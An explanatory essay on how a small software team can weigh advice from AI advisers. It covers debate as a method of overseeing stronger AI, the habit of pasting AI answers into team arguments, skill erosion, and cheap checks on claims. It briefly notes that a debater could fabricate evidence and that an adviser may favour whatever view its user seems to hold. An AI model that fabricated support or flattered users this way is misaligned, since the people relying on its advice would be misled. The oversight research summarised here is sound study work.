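A single adviser has no opponent to point out what it left out. In *debate*, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They assumed that when an able opponent is looking for lies, telling the truth convincingly is easier than lying convincingly.

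Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported an early success with debate. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and debated a question about it for three rounds. One argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judges were novices about the story because they saw the arguments but never the story itself. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text exactly.

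| Judge | No help | One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Only 21 of the 30 people recruited as judges remained after training and a test, and they then had weeks of practice, so they were not typical novices. Still, they came close to the 89% that earlier readers had scored on hard questions with the story in front of them. They were also good at judging when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements made with at least 75% confidence after reading a debate, about two-thirds of the questions remained and 94% of the answers were right.

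When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate if they were reading debates but less accurate if they were hearing from only one adviser. The presence of an opponent seems to explain the difference. Novice human judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than those who only read the transcript.

Later results are more mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19, about which many already had firm beliefs, were right 70.1% of the time with debate. AI judges with invented personal profiles were right 78.5% of the time. However, Carro and colleagues' review describes earlier experiments in which short debates did not help people. It also describes earlier experiments in which the debaters had no information that the judges lacked, and debate did not consistently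 beat judges who answered alone.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues is closer to the booking team's situation, because the debaters had no story to quote and the judges had to weigh short arguments about an unfamiliar field. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, but that is still only a little better than a coin toss. It is about nine points higher than the accuracy of the group that heard from one adviser, but with roughly a hundred people in each experiment, that gap could be due to chance. Accuracy reached 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote.

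Handing the decision to an AI judge is riskier than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after reading debates, and in Carro and colleagues' experiments no way of combining several AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. AI criticism can still be useful, and Walsh reports a recommendation that companies use separate AI systems to criticise the output of others.

### Why debate needs something to check

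Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates in which the debaters can present verified evidence. They point out that without quotations marked as verified, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was correct, and a judge who had never seen the text could not find out. In the stricter form of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters find the one step in the argument that decides the debate, and the judge needs to assess only that step.

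Debate can reduce a hard technical question to one the team can check. Suppose the adviser arguing for the distributed database claims that it supports every feature the booking code uses. Its opponent replies that the database lacks one of them, a kind of lock that stops two customers from booking the same seat, and cites the manual page that lists it as unsupported. The team may not understand locks, but it can check whether the page says so.

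Suppose one AI adviser recommends a migration and its opponent replies that small teams usually regret such migrations. If the first adviser answers that they usually regret waiting, the team is back to judging the advisers on style. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) similarly warns that when nothing can settle who is right, AI judges may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

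According to Carro and colleagues' review, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This condition is easy to meet when the judges are novices. However, the review also describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best but every method became less successful as the stronger system's lead over its overseer grew. A debate on database internals may therefore reach a point where the novice can no longer follow what either side is quoting.

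Even a well-run debate exposes only what the debaters disagree about. If both assume that customers cause the load on the booking server, neither has reason to challenge that assumption, and the hourly report never comes up. The team may then become more confident in the shared mistake, because two capable opponents seemed to question everything for three rounds and did not dispute it.

The experiments also guaranteed that one of the two debaters had the right answer. A team has no such guarantee when it chooses the two positions itself. If the right option is among them 80% of the time, and the team picks it in 88% of those debates, the team will be right in only about 70% of cases. It should therefore let the debaters propose a third option. A model told to argue for a distributed database also no longer reveals what it would have recommended, which is another reason to collect each adviser's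 own answer first.

### Questions whose answers a team can check

Explanations, objections and debates are more useful when they end in a statement the team can check for itself. Some questions produce such statements more reliably than "Why?" or "Are you sure?"

One useful question is "What would show this to be wrong?" An adviser that expects the booking server to fail at three times its present traffic should be able to name a sign that the server is already under strain, such as queries that have to wait during the busiest hour. The team should then ask the adviser that expects the server to last what it predicts for the same measurement. If the predictions differ, the team has a *discriminating test*, an observation whose likely result depends on which recommendation is right. If they are the same, the measurement cannot show which is right. The team should record both predictions before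 taking the measurement, since an adviser can explain away almost any result afterwards. Sometimes no adviser can name a test that would take less time than the migration, and the team then knows that it would be taking the recommendation on trust.

The team can also ask which assumptions would reverse the recommendation if they were false. A model asked only for its assumptions can easily list twenty when just two make a difference. An adviser might reply that its answer assumes fivefold growth and a load that comes mainly from customers, not from background jobs. The booking team knows about its hourly report but never thought to mention it, and the mention of background jobs may be enough for the team to see that the report matters.

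Finally, the team can ask which source supports a claim, and request the exact passage. Someone then has to open the source outside the chat, because a quotation from the adviser is only another of its statements. Most people can confirm that a passage exists, and they can often see whether it fits their case, for example if a warning about PostgreSQL is ten years old or comes from a company that sells the alternative. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the adviser chose it badly. Khan and colleagues examined the debates in which human judges picked the wrong answer, and found that the most common cause was a weak case from the debater who was right, usually because it had quoted the wrong parts of the story. So it is worth asking both each adviser and its rival for the passage that counts most strongly against that adviser's recommendation.

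## How do teams use AI answers in arguments with one another?

One member of a team often asks an AI adviser and then brings the answer to colleagues who already have opinions. In *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (2026), a developer describes group conversations that go on until someone interrupts: "I'm going to create a GPT chat here, let's see what it says".

People can use an AI answer in an argument as a source of points to consider, as a vote, or as an authority. Suppose the booking team is arguing about its server, and one developer reads out an adviser's reply. If the developer adds, "It mentions that background jobs can cause a lot of load. Do we have any?", they are using the reply as a source of points. The others can look at the list of jobs, and it makes no difference who or what raised the question. If the developer says, "That makes two AI systems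 out of three for moving", they are counting the reply as a vote, and its weight depends on how accurate and independent the advisers are. If the developer says, "It says we have to move, so can we stop going round in circles?", they are using the reply as an authority, which would end the argument without anyone assessing the reasons.

A team can reasonably treat a reply as an authority if it has good evidence that the adviser is reliable on such questions. But the team can use the same reply for all three purposes within a minute, and may not notice when it stops discussing the reply's points and starts deferring to it.

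### Eighteen pairs design a parking app

For *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 18 pairs of software professionals up to 90 minutes to design an app that helps students find bicycle parking on a university campus. The partners worked over Zoom and could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. The sessions ran from September 2023 to February 2024 with a chatbot that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far weaker model than today's. The researchers chose a task that needed no special knowledge, so participants could judge most of what they read.

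Two pairs gave the chatbot no role in the design. Five used it as an information source, for example to learn about Google Maps, and worked out the design themselves. Eight had it generate parts of the design, such as a data model, which they usually corrected. Three had it produce the entire design document through a long series of instructions.

Most pairs picked what they wanted from the chatbot's replies. One pair kept three of the ten requirements it suggested. Only three pairs asked the chatbot to make a decision for them. One of these asked which server architecture to use, and the chatbot listed trade-offs and suggested that the pair choose. Another asked for a widely supported app framework that was easy to learn, and adopted the chatbot's recommendation, React Native.

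An AI answer could also settle a matter without anyone treating it as an authority. Participants liked having a first draft, but only three pairs looked for an alternative to the one they got. Jackson and colleagues call this early *anchoring*, because people settle on the first appealing proposal and explore less. If the booking team's first AI answer is a migration plan, the team may start discussing the order of the steps without having decided to migrate.

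Of the 16 pairs that used the chatbot for their design, ten mainly shared one conversation, with one partner typing and the other often watching and suggesting changes. This helped them keep a common understanding. The other six mainly used separate conversations. One pair deliberately typed similar prompts into both to get different answers to compare. Separate conversations sometimes led to "context drift", in which the conversations diverged and so did the chatbot's answers. Two partners who were each asking it for the whole design noticed that they were getting different designs and switched to a single conversation.

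Two developers on a video call will notice fairly quickly if they start to describe the server differently. If each discusses it separately with an AI adviser for two weeks, they may not notice, and could mistake a difference in what they typed for a technical disagreement.

The study did not measure whether the chatbot made the designs better. Most participants had chosen their own partner, so they had less to argue about than many teams do. Even the novices checked the answers carefully, but a design for bicycle parking is much easier to check than a forecast about a database. One novice still wanted help from senior developers, because beginners "don't even know the gaps of what we don't know".

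### What developers report about their own teams

Brylander and Franz (2026) interviewed 11 developers for *AI in the Loop*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. One interviewee said that when two colleagues have rival ideas that seem about equally good, someone fairly often sends both to an AI system and asks for the pros and cons. This is a sensible way to collect points, provided the team then discusses them rather than just adopting the idea with the longer list of pros.

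About 63% of the survey respondents agreed that AI tools had changed how their team makes day-to-day decisions, but 75% did not think that responsibility for decisions about code had moved from people to AI. The developers evidently think they are taking advice from AI and are still in charge.

Team members can't always see how much AI advice their colleagues are taking. One interviewee could not tell whether teammates' suggestions came from a chat with an AI system or a web search. Brylander and Franz call this "provenance invisibility". It matters whenever a team considers how many people support an option. If three of the four booking developers favour moving, they may all have read the same AI answer rather than formed their opinions independently.

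Brylander and Franz warn that their interviewees may have described themselves as more careful than they are under deadline pressure, because the profession now expects caution about AI. But one interviewee said that their team had already been lax about reviewing one another's code, and that people "stopped caring entirely" when someone added an AI reviewer.

### Who does the work when someone pastes an answer?

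Many of these arguments happen in code review, where colleagues inspect a change before it joins the shared code. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among reviewers who answered the question, 24% reported that a change's author could not explain or justify it at least half the time. Of those who compared this with before AI, 49% found it more common and 26% less common. One interviewee described asking authors why they had not done something differently and being told that the AI did it and they had left it like that.

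Some reviewers pass on AI output too. When Newman and colleagues asked how people used AI for review, 13% reported posting its comments by hand without changing them, and 23% had a tool post them automatically. More people selected or edited the comments first. An interviewee pointed out that a reviewer can now tell an author "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me", and the author can reply that they don't know why the AI wrote the code that way. This may spare feelings, and respondents tended to think authors now take criticism less personally. But then neither person is committed to a position the other could question.

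Practitioners' blogs describe the same habit in design discussions, though they report the writers' own experience and do not measure how common the habit is. In Terrible Software's *"ChatGPT said this" Is Lazy*, a blogger complains of colleagues who answer hours of careful work with "ChatGPT thinks that" and a wall of text. The reader has to work out whether the advice fits the situation, which parts the colleague agrees with, and whether the colleague has read it.

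Someone who pastes an AI answer into an argument does not need to defend it, because they didn't write it and may have no view on the question. If a colleague objects, they can paste the objection into the chat and return with another page of text. The reader has to check the answer, which takes far longer than generating it. If an answer makes ten claims and each takes ten minutes to check, a colleague spends 100 minutes on text that took a minute to produce. If they give up after refuting four claims, the other six go unchallenged, and anyone following the argument may conclude that the answer was mostly right.

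A survey by Stanford researchers and BetterUp, a coaching company, gives a rough idea of how much time office workers in general lose to poor AI-generated material. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) quotes the researchers' description of "workslop" as AI-generated content that "appears polished but lacks real substance". According to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*, the survey covered 1,150 US desk workers, who estimated that each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. Close to half also thought less of the colleague who had sent the material, though the sender may never find out.

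A long answer can also discourage people from objecting. In *Conversing from behind the curtain*, Hegarty describes this happening at the digital studio ustwo and calls it *completion deference*. A polished, complete proposal feels almost inevitable because people assume it took a lot of effort. On recent projects, a team member produced such a proposal without knowing the background that the rest of the team had built up. Colleagues could write a detailed critique of every wrong point, accept the whole thing, or reject it outright, which "feels mean". Hegarty compares this to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people carry on because they have already spent so much, except that here the effort is largely an illusion.

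*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found similar complaints in a large sample of articles and Reddit threads. Practitioners wrote that polished AI code makes reviewers less vigilant, and that nobody can explain why the code is the way it is when there was no human intention behind it. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from these opinions, which they present as a proposal for others to test.

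### Two colleagues citing two advisers

A colleague who receives a pasted AI answer can ask another AI system to write the reply. Both people then spend equally little effort, but the team may have no more evidence than before. If the two systems are equally reliable and disagree, their answers cancel out, and each system may only have favoured the view its user seemed to hold.

People can also choose which answers to show. Suppose a developer who wants to move asks up to three advisers, stops as soon as one agrees, and shows the team only that answer. Assume again that each adviser is independently right 70% of the time, and that the team starts with even odds. If moving is right, the developer will find an adviser who agrees in 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of cases. If moving is wrong, the developer will still find one in 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of cases. The answer the team sees therefore has a 60% chance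 of being right (97.3 out of 163), compared with 70% if the developer had asked once and reported the answer either way. If the developer is willing to ask up to ten advisers, the chance falls to 51%.

The developer can do this without being dishonest. Someone who rewords a question because the first reply "missed the point", and stops when a reply seems sensible, is selecting answers in much the same way.

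Two conflicting answers are still worth reading if they contain different facts. The team might read in one that its version of PostgreSQL will soon stop receiving security updates, and in the other that the distributed database needs at least three machines. It can check both statements, which are useful even though the opposing recommendations don't settle the argument.

### Why AI answers belong in the argument

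A junior developer who doubts a senior colleague's plan may not know enough to say what is wrong with it, and an AI adviser can help them phrase the doubt as a question. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of software developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms, reports that one participant found discussions with colleagues more effective after exploring an unfamiliar topic with ChatGPT or Copilot. Other participants worried that people would ask AI instead of a more experienced colleague, and that the team would talk less.

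Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can help juniors disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), people with a junior role joined group discussions with an AI devil's advocate. One felt that it "gave a little more power to minority opinions".

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed decisions such as whom to promote to team leader. In one condition, an AI system regularly joined the chat to question the majority's view. This improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. In another condition, the junior could also privately send the system an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors took part more in this condition, but they were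 less satisfied and felt less safe speaking up.

The results suggest that an AI system helps a junior more by making disagreement normal than by speaking for them. However, Lee and colleagues set out to measure participation, satisfaction, mental workload and how safe people felt, not whether the groups made better decisions. Their AI system also took part in the discussion, unlike one that a junior consults privately beforehand.

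Developers sometimes use AI answers to question their company's own specialist. Suppose the booking company hires a database administrator, who expects the server to last, and a developer cites an AI answer to argue that it won't. The administrator has studied the server's logs, while the AI had only what the developer typed, so its conclusion deserves little weight against the administrator's. If the developer presents the answer as an authority, the team is only choosing whom to defer to. But the answer may contain a good question, such as whether the administrator's estimate allows for the hourly report. The administrator can answer that in a sentence or two, or may realise that the estimate needs changing.

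Experts can also end arguments without giving reasons. In *AI Didn't Break Your Culture. It Exposed It*, a former team leader admits having been the team's "oracle", a role that ChatGPT could later fill just as easily. The engineers had deferred to the leader because nobody had ever tested their judgement. "I've been doing this for twenty years" is better evidence than "ChatGPT recommended something else", because experience is some indication of competence, but neither remark gives colleagues a reason they can examine.

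Hegarty also warns against rejecting work wholesale because it seems to come from AI. A claim about how many bookings a server can handle is true or false whoever makes it, but some reviewers go out of their way to find fault with work that seems AI-generated, or with everything a particular colleague produces.

### A fair rule for citing AI answers

Whoever brings a recommendation into an argument should do the work of making it checkable. A fair rule would have that person state four things:

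- The claim, in a sentence or two of their own.
- Its source, such as an AI adviser, a manual or their own experience.
- What they asked, including the facts they supplied and any answers that disagreed.
- What observation would refute the claim.

A developer on a booking system might write: "The server will start to struggle at three times our Saturday traffic. Two AI advisers said so and a third disagreed. I gave them last month's traffic figures but nothing about background jobs. If we test a copy of the server at that traffic and queries don't have to wait, the claim is wrong." Teammates then have one claim to examine instead of several pages, and somebody may notice that the developer didn't tell the advisers about the hourly report job.

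The rule does not require people to defend technical reasoning they don't understand, because novices could then never raise anything. Saying "I can't judge this, but it worries me" is a good way to introduce an AI answer, because it gives colleagues a point to consider without presenting the matter as settled.

The rule should cover everyone, including the database administrator. If it covered only AI answers, people would have a reason to hide that their ideas came from AI. It should also apply only to decisions that are hard to reverse, since a team that demands four statements before every small choice will soon ignore the rule. Because an AI adviser can write all four statements in seconds, it helps to discuss them aloud so that colleagues can ask further questions.

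Practitioners have proposed similar rules. The former team leader wants engineers to be able to say what they considered, what they chose and what they are watching in case they were wrong, and says one such written record prevented an unnecessary migration. Hegarty suggests labelling AI-drafted work and making "reject and redo it smaller" a normal response to a large proposal. A practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues claims that code review improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse.

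Nobody appears to have tested any such rule by comparing teams that follow it with teams that don't. The nearest evidence is developers' opinions of related practices. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% of respondents had used or seen the practice of giving reviewers more context on what the author intended, and 26% ranked it among the two most helpful. For explaining how the author had used AI and how well they understood the change, the figures were 18% and 10%, and some interviewees doubted that such disclosures were useful. Newman and colleagues caution that finding a practice helpful doesn't show that it works. A proper test would also have to establish which decisions were right, which is hard for choices like the booking team's.

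## What does continued reliance do to a team's own judgement?

Suppose the booking team follows its two advisers and moves to the distributed database. The four developers had learned a fair amount from running their old server, such as which queries slowed down on Saturdays and how to restore a backup, but much of that knowledge does not carry over. In the first week, the new database rejects some bookings. Nobody on the team knows whether this is a fault or normal behaviour, so they ask an adviser, which recommends changing a setting. The errors stop, but nobody on the team can explain the new setting, so they are even less able to check the advice they get on the next problem.

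*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind, based on a review of 76 sources, mostly practitioner articles. *Cognitive debt* is the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to work on it. People widen the gap when they accept answers without thinking them through, and a wider gap may force them to accept more answers this way because they can no longer evaluate them. Tavantzis and colleagues add that researchers still need to investigate this loop. Experiments have tested parts of it, but mostly with code rather than advice, and over an hour or two rather than months.

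### Choosing a system and repairing it

A team can depend on AI to choose a system, to run and repair it, or both. The team makes the choice only once. If every AI service shut down the day after the migration, the booking team would still have its new database and could hire an administrator who knows it. Dependence for repair lasts as long as the system does, and it matters most when something has just broken. A practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues writes that a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it describes a problem that a team would not see on the day it accepts the advice.

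The booking team now depends on AI both to choose its database and to repair it, so the adviser that recommended the database also explains why it fails. Either kind of reliance can occur without the other. If the team had accepted a recommendation to stay on PostgreSQL, it would have relied on AI for the choice but could still have made most repairs itself. Another team might need AI for every repair to a database that a good consultant chose years ago.

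*Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 AI-assisted programming sessions, found that developers often reported faults with messages as short as "still not working" and left the diagnosis to the assistant. They also asked it to explain how the code worked and to check the result. The study warns that the assistant may then become the only judge of whether the code is correct. The booking team's adviser might treat every rejected booking as a settings problem when some rejections are a reason to doubt the move.

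### What developers in Bangladesh reported

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, and watched 14 developers build a small web application with their usual AI tools. All but one of the survey respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI code that later showed a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. Only a quarter reported reading every line of AI code thoroughly before running it.

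The two highest figures show how many respondents have had these experiences, but not how often. Someone who has accepted one faulty piece of code in three years counts the same as someone who does so every week. The survey also did not ask the same questions about code from colleagues, and most experienced developers have probably accepted a subtle bug written by a human too.

Partway through the observed sessions, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Two more had typed almost none of their code but were just as fast. Their teams had given the AI a shared file of conventions, so it had produced code in a structure they already knew. Another developer kept up with the code by deliberately reading the name of every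 function the AI generated.

Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding followed authorship or shared conventions, not seniority. Their evidence that authorship and conventions matter is better than their evidence that seniority does not. An intern was among the quickest, but all three developers who could not find their code were juniors. Experience also made a difference in the survey, where only 10% to 13% of people with up to seven years of programming experience read every line thoroughly, compared with about half of those with eight years or more.

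The survey also found that people who read AI code more carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Careful reading may well prevent bugs, but conscientious people may do both, or people with easier work may have more time to read. Someone who never looks closely may also miss bugs and so report too few. Everyone answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether anyone's judgement had got worse, although 28.4% felt their skills were eroding. The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and Facebook groups, and watched each developer for no more than an hour.

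Larger datasets would not necessarily settle the question. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether they are gaining new ones. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Learning an unfamiliar tool with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment with developers learning Trio, a Python library for software that handles several operations at once. Anthropic, the AI company that funded the study, reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio. They had 35 minutes to build two features. To separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it, the researchers randomly gave some participants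 an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a developer needs most when an AI answer is wrong. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

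The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant, as the researchers found when they watched the screen recordings.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
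| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. They ran into many errors and fixed them on their own. The four who had the AI find and fix their errors learned least and took longest. Their approach is the closest to what the booking team does when it pastes in an error message. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

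Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects that the study used GPT-4o, already an old model at the time, and that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping its code. Without that half, the AI users were 25% faster. Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand over, but argues that they may learn as much overall if they complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would need to complete a third more tasks to break even. That could happen with everyday coding, but a company may change its main database once in ten years, so the team cannot make up for what it failed to learn by doing many more migrations.

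### Finding faults in code the AI wrote

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested more directly whether people notice that something is wrong, which is not quite the same as learning a library. Thirty-five students, academics and developers each wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in their own code, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code.

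People who worked with the chatbot thus partly understood the resulting program. They also saved about ten minutes of programming and spent only half a minute longer looking for faults. For a small program, that may be worthwhile even though they missed a few more faults. But they looked for the faults in the same session, when they could still remember some of the code. A developer who has to repair a year-old database configuration is probably more like someone reading unfamiliar code.

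In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web-based game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users built a more complete game but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When both groups had to extend their games without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for their more complete starting point.

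People who lack this understanding may not know where to look for a fault. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices who had used AI without restrictions searched for a planted fault among the buttons and other visible parts of an application, when it was in the code that fetched the data.

Reliance may also make people less willing to work through problems without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some participants use GPT-5 for fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, the AI group then solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had AI. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% and skipped more problems,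 while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the group without AI. The effect was modest, and fraction problems are very different from database administration, but the effect appeared after about 15 minutes.

### Knowledge helps people use AI

A team that loses technical knowledge may also get less from its advisers. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 graduate students through a data science course in spring 2025. In a timed exercise, students with more technical experience clearly outperformed novices when neither had AI, but not when both did. On four later assignments, each lasting two weeks with AI available throughout, technical experience again predicted higher grades, but familiarity with language models did not.

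One possible reason, based on the logs, is that novices used AI mostly to get past immediate obstacles such as error messages, while experienced students wrote clearer prompts and also used it to improve their plans. The study cannot show how much AI narrowed the gap on the longer assignments, because nobody did those without it. Still, the study gives the booking team a reason to keep some knowledge of databases, even if the team intends to ask an adviser every time.

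### How is this different from relying on a compiler?

Any division of labour leaves some people without skills they would otherwise have. Few web developers could write a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run, and few could build the cloud services that host their software. Tavantzis and colleagues acknowledge that developers have always reused code they did not fully understand. Goedecke adds that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn about it. Hardwig argued that it is often rational to defer to those who know more. If so, a team has no general duty to keep every skill it once had.

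This argument is right that losing a skill is not always harmful, but whether the loss is safe depends on what protects the team afterwards. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers. One participant was content not to know how a component works inside if it is contained and its properties are measurable. Compilers and cloud services largely meet that condition, for reasons that apply less well to an AI adviser.

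No document defines the right answer to "Should this company move to a distributed database?", so a team cannot check an agent's advice against one. It can check a compiler or a cloud service that way. The rules of a programming language define what each statement should do, so a developer can show that a compiler got something wrong without ever having looked inside it. A cloud provider documents what its service does and often commits to a level of availability.

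Compilers are also widely tested, since so many programs pass through the same compiler that someone else has usually found a fault first. Many people use the same AI models too, but each team asks about its own system, and a needless migration rarely leads to a fault report that could warn the next team.

A compiler is also stable, so a team can keep one version for years and expect it to translate the same code the same way. An AI adviser may answer the same question differently tomorrow, and its provider may replace the model.

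Finally, somebody answers for compilers and cloud services. Compiler maintainers accept fault reports, and a cloud provider has a contract with its customers. An AI company may take responsibility for keeping its service running, but it usually does not guarantee that a recommendation suits a particular business. In the discussion that van Heesch and colleagues report, a participant speaking from a legal perspective wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". For an AI recommendation, that person will normally be someone on the team that accepted it.

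Compilers and cloud services can still fail, but these protections help their users find out about a failure and get it fixed without understanding the internals. The distributed database offers most of the same protection, since it has a manual, other users, fixed versions and perhaps a support contract. The comparison with compilers therefore works quite well for the database but badly for the adviser that recommended it and now tells the team how to repair it.

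The team can keep more of this protection by staying close to the database's standard settings, which thousands of other users have tried. Each unusual setting it adopts on an adviser's recommendation makes it more likely that nobody else has tested the team's configuration.

### What a team should know in any case

The booking team needs to know how to detect a failure, how to undo the choice and whom to call, but it does not need to understand how its database divides data between machines.

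A database that loses a booking or records it twice may appear to be running normally. Someone should know how many bookings arrive per minute on an ordinary Saturday and how long customers wait. The team can also compare payments with bookings every night. These checks rely on the developers' knowledge of their own business rather than an adviser's assurance that all is well. The team should start them before the migration, so that it has figures from the old server for comparison.

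Undoing a move to a new database may be simple in the first hour, when the team can switch back to the old server. A week later, the new database holds bookings that the old one lacks, so somebody has to know how to copy them back and how long that takes. The team should write down the point when going back stops being practical, such as the day it cancels the old server. Moving one part of the system at a time postpones that point.

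An adviser can write the instructions for going back, but a person should then follow them on a spare machine without its help. Until someone does, the instructions are another answer that nobody has checked. One participant in the discussion reported by van Heesch and colleagues made a similar point with a comparison to pilots, who must fly for a certain amount of time without the autopilot.

The team should also find a person or firm that knows this database, and agree terms and hours with them before anything breaks. Whoever answers the call will want to know what the team has changed and why. A practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues observes that "the codebase persists. The justification does not." For every setting changed on an adviser's recommendation, the team can record the old value, the new one and the problem the change was meant to solve. Each record takes about a minute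 to write, and it also lets the team reverse a repair that made things worse.

Not everyone has to know all of this, because a gap in one person's knowledge does little harm if a colleague can fill it. But in a team of four, at least two people should be able to restore the old system, since one of them will sometimes be on holiday.

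## What evidence can a team gather without becoming expert?

The four developers with the booking server cannot judge an argument about database design, but they can read a manual page, time a query and count failed bookings. Much of the evidence they need takes no more skill than that, once they know what to look for. They can work that out in six steps:

1. Write down the decision, the options and the date by which the team has to choose.
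2. Split each adviser's recommendation into separate claims.
3. Find the claims that would change the choice if they were false.
4. Ask every adviser to predict an observable result for those claims, before anyone runs a test.
5. Run the cheapest test on which the predictions differ.
6. Record the result beside the predictions.

### From a recommendation to something the team can measure

A requirement such as "the database must scale" is too vague to test. In Attribute-Driven Design (ADD), a step-by-step method for designing software systems, architects describe each required quality as a scenario, usually with a number in it. Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025), in *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, had an AI system use this method with a human architect. They gave it a written description of the steps because models tended to invent steps. The resulting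 designs came close to established solutions but only partly met the requirements.

A team can use the scenarios without the rest of the method. The booking team might write, "At three times the load of last Saturday's busiest hour, 99 bookings in 100 finish within two seconds." The team can check whether a system does that without knowing anything about databases. The list of options should include staying on the present server and postponing the decision, even if no adviser mentioned them.

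The recommendation to move rests on several claims: traffic will triple by next summer, the present server cannot handle triple the traffic, the new database can, it supports every feature the booking code uses, and four people can keep it running. For each claim, the team can ask whether it would choose differently if the claim were false. The claim about the present server deserves a proper test, because the team has little reason to move if that server can handle triple the traffic. The claim about features matters only if the team is inclined to move, but it makes sense to check it first, because someone can compare the features with the manual in ten minutes and one missing feature could rule out the move. If an adviser adds that distributed databases are the industry standard, the team can skip that claim, because the team would make the same choice either way.

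People who are new to a field seem to question answers that don't suit their project much more readily than answers that are wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students reported intervening 172 times, for example by changing the output or rewording the prompt. In 74.4% of these interventions, the problem was poor fit, such as an answer that was too generic or too complex for the project, while 16.9% involved something incorrect.

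The tools may have made more mistakes than this suggests, because the students rated 82.2% of the outputs as perfect and the researchers did not check whether those outputs were right. Students also had to describe an intervention only if they had marked the output as flawed, and the course emphasised requirements and design more than programming. But the pattern is plausible, because students know their own project better than they know the field. The booking team would notice at once if an answer assumed that the team had staff on call at night. It would probably miss a wrong figure for what PostgreSQL can handle unless it looked outside the conversation. The students brought in outside evidence, such as documentation, in only eight of the 172 interventions.

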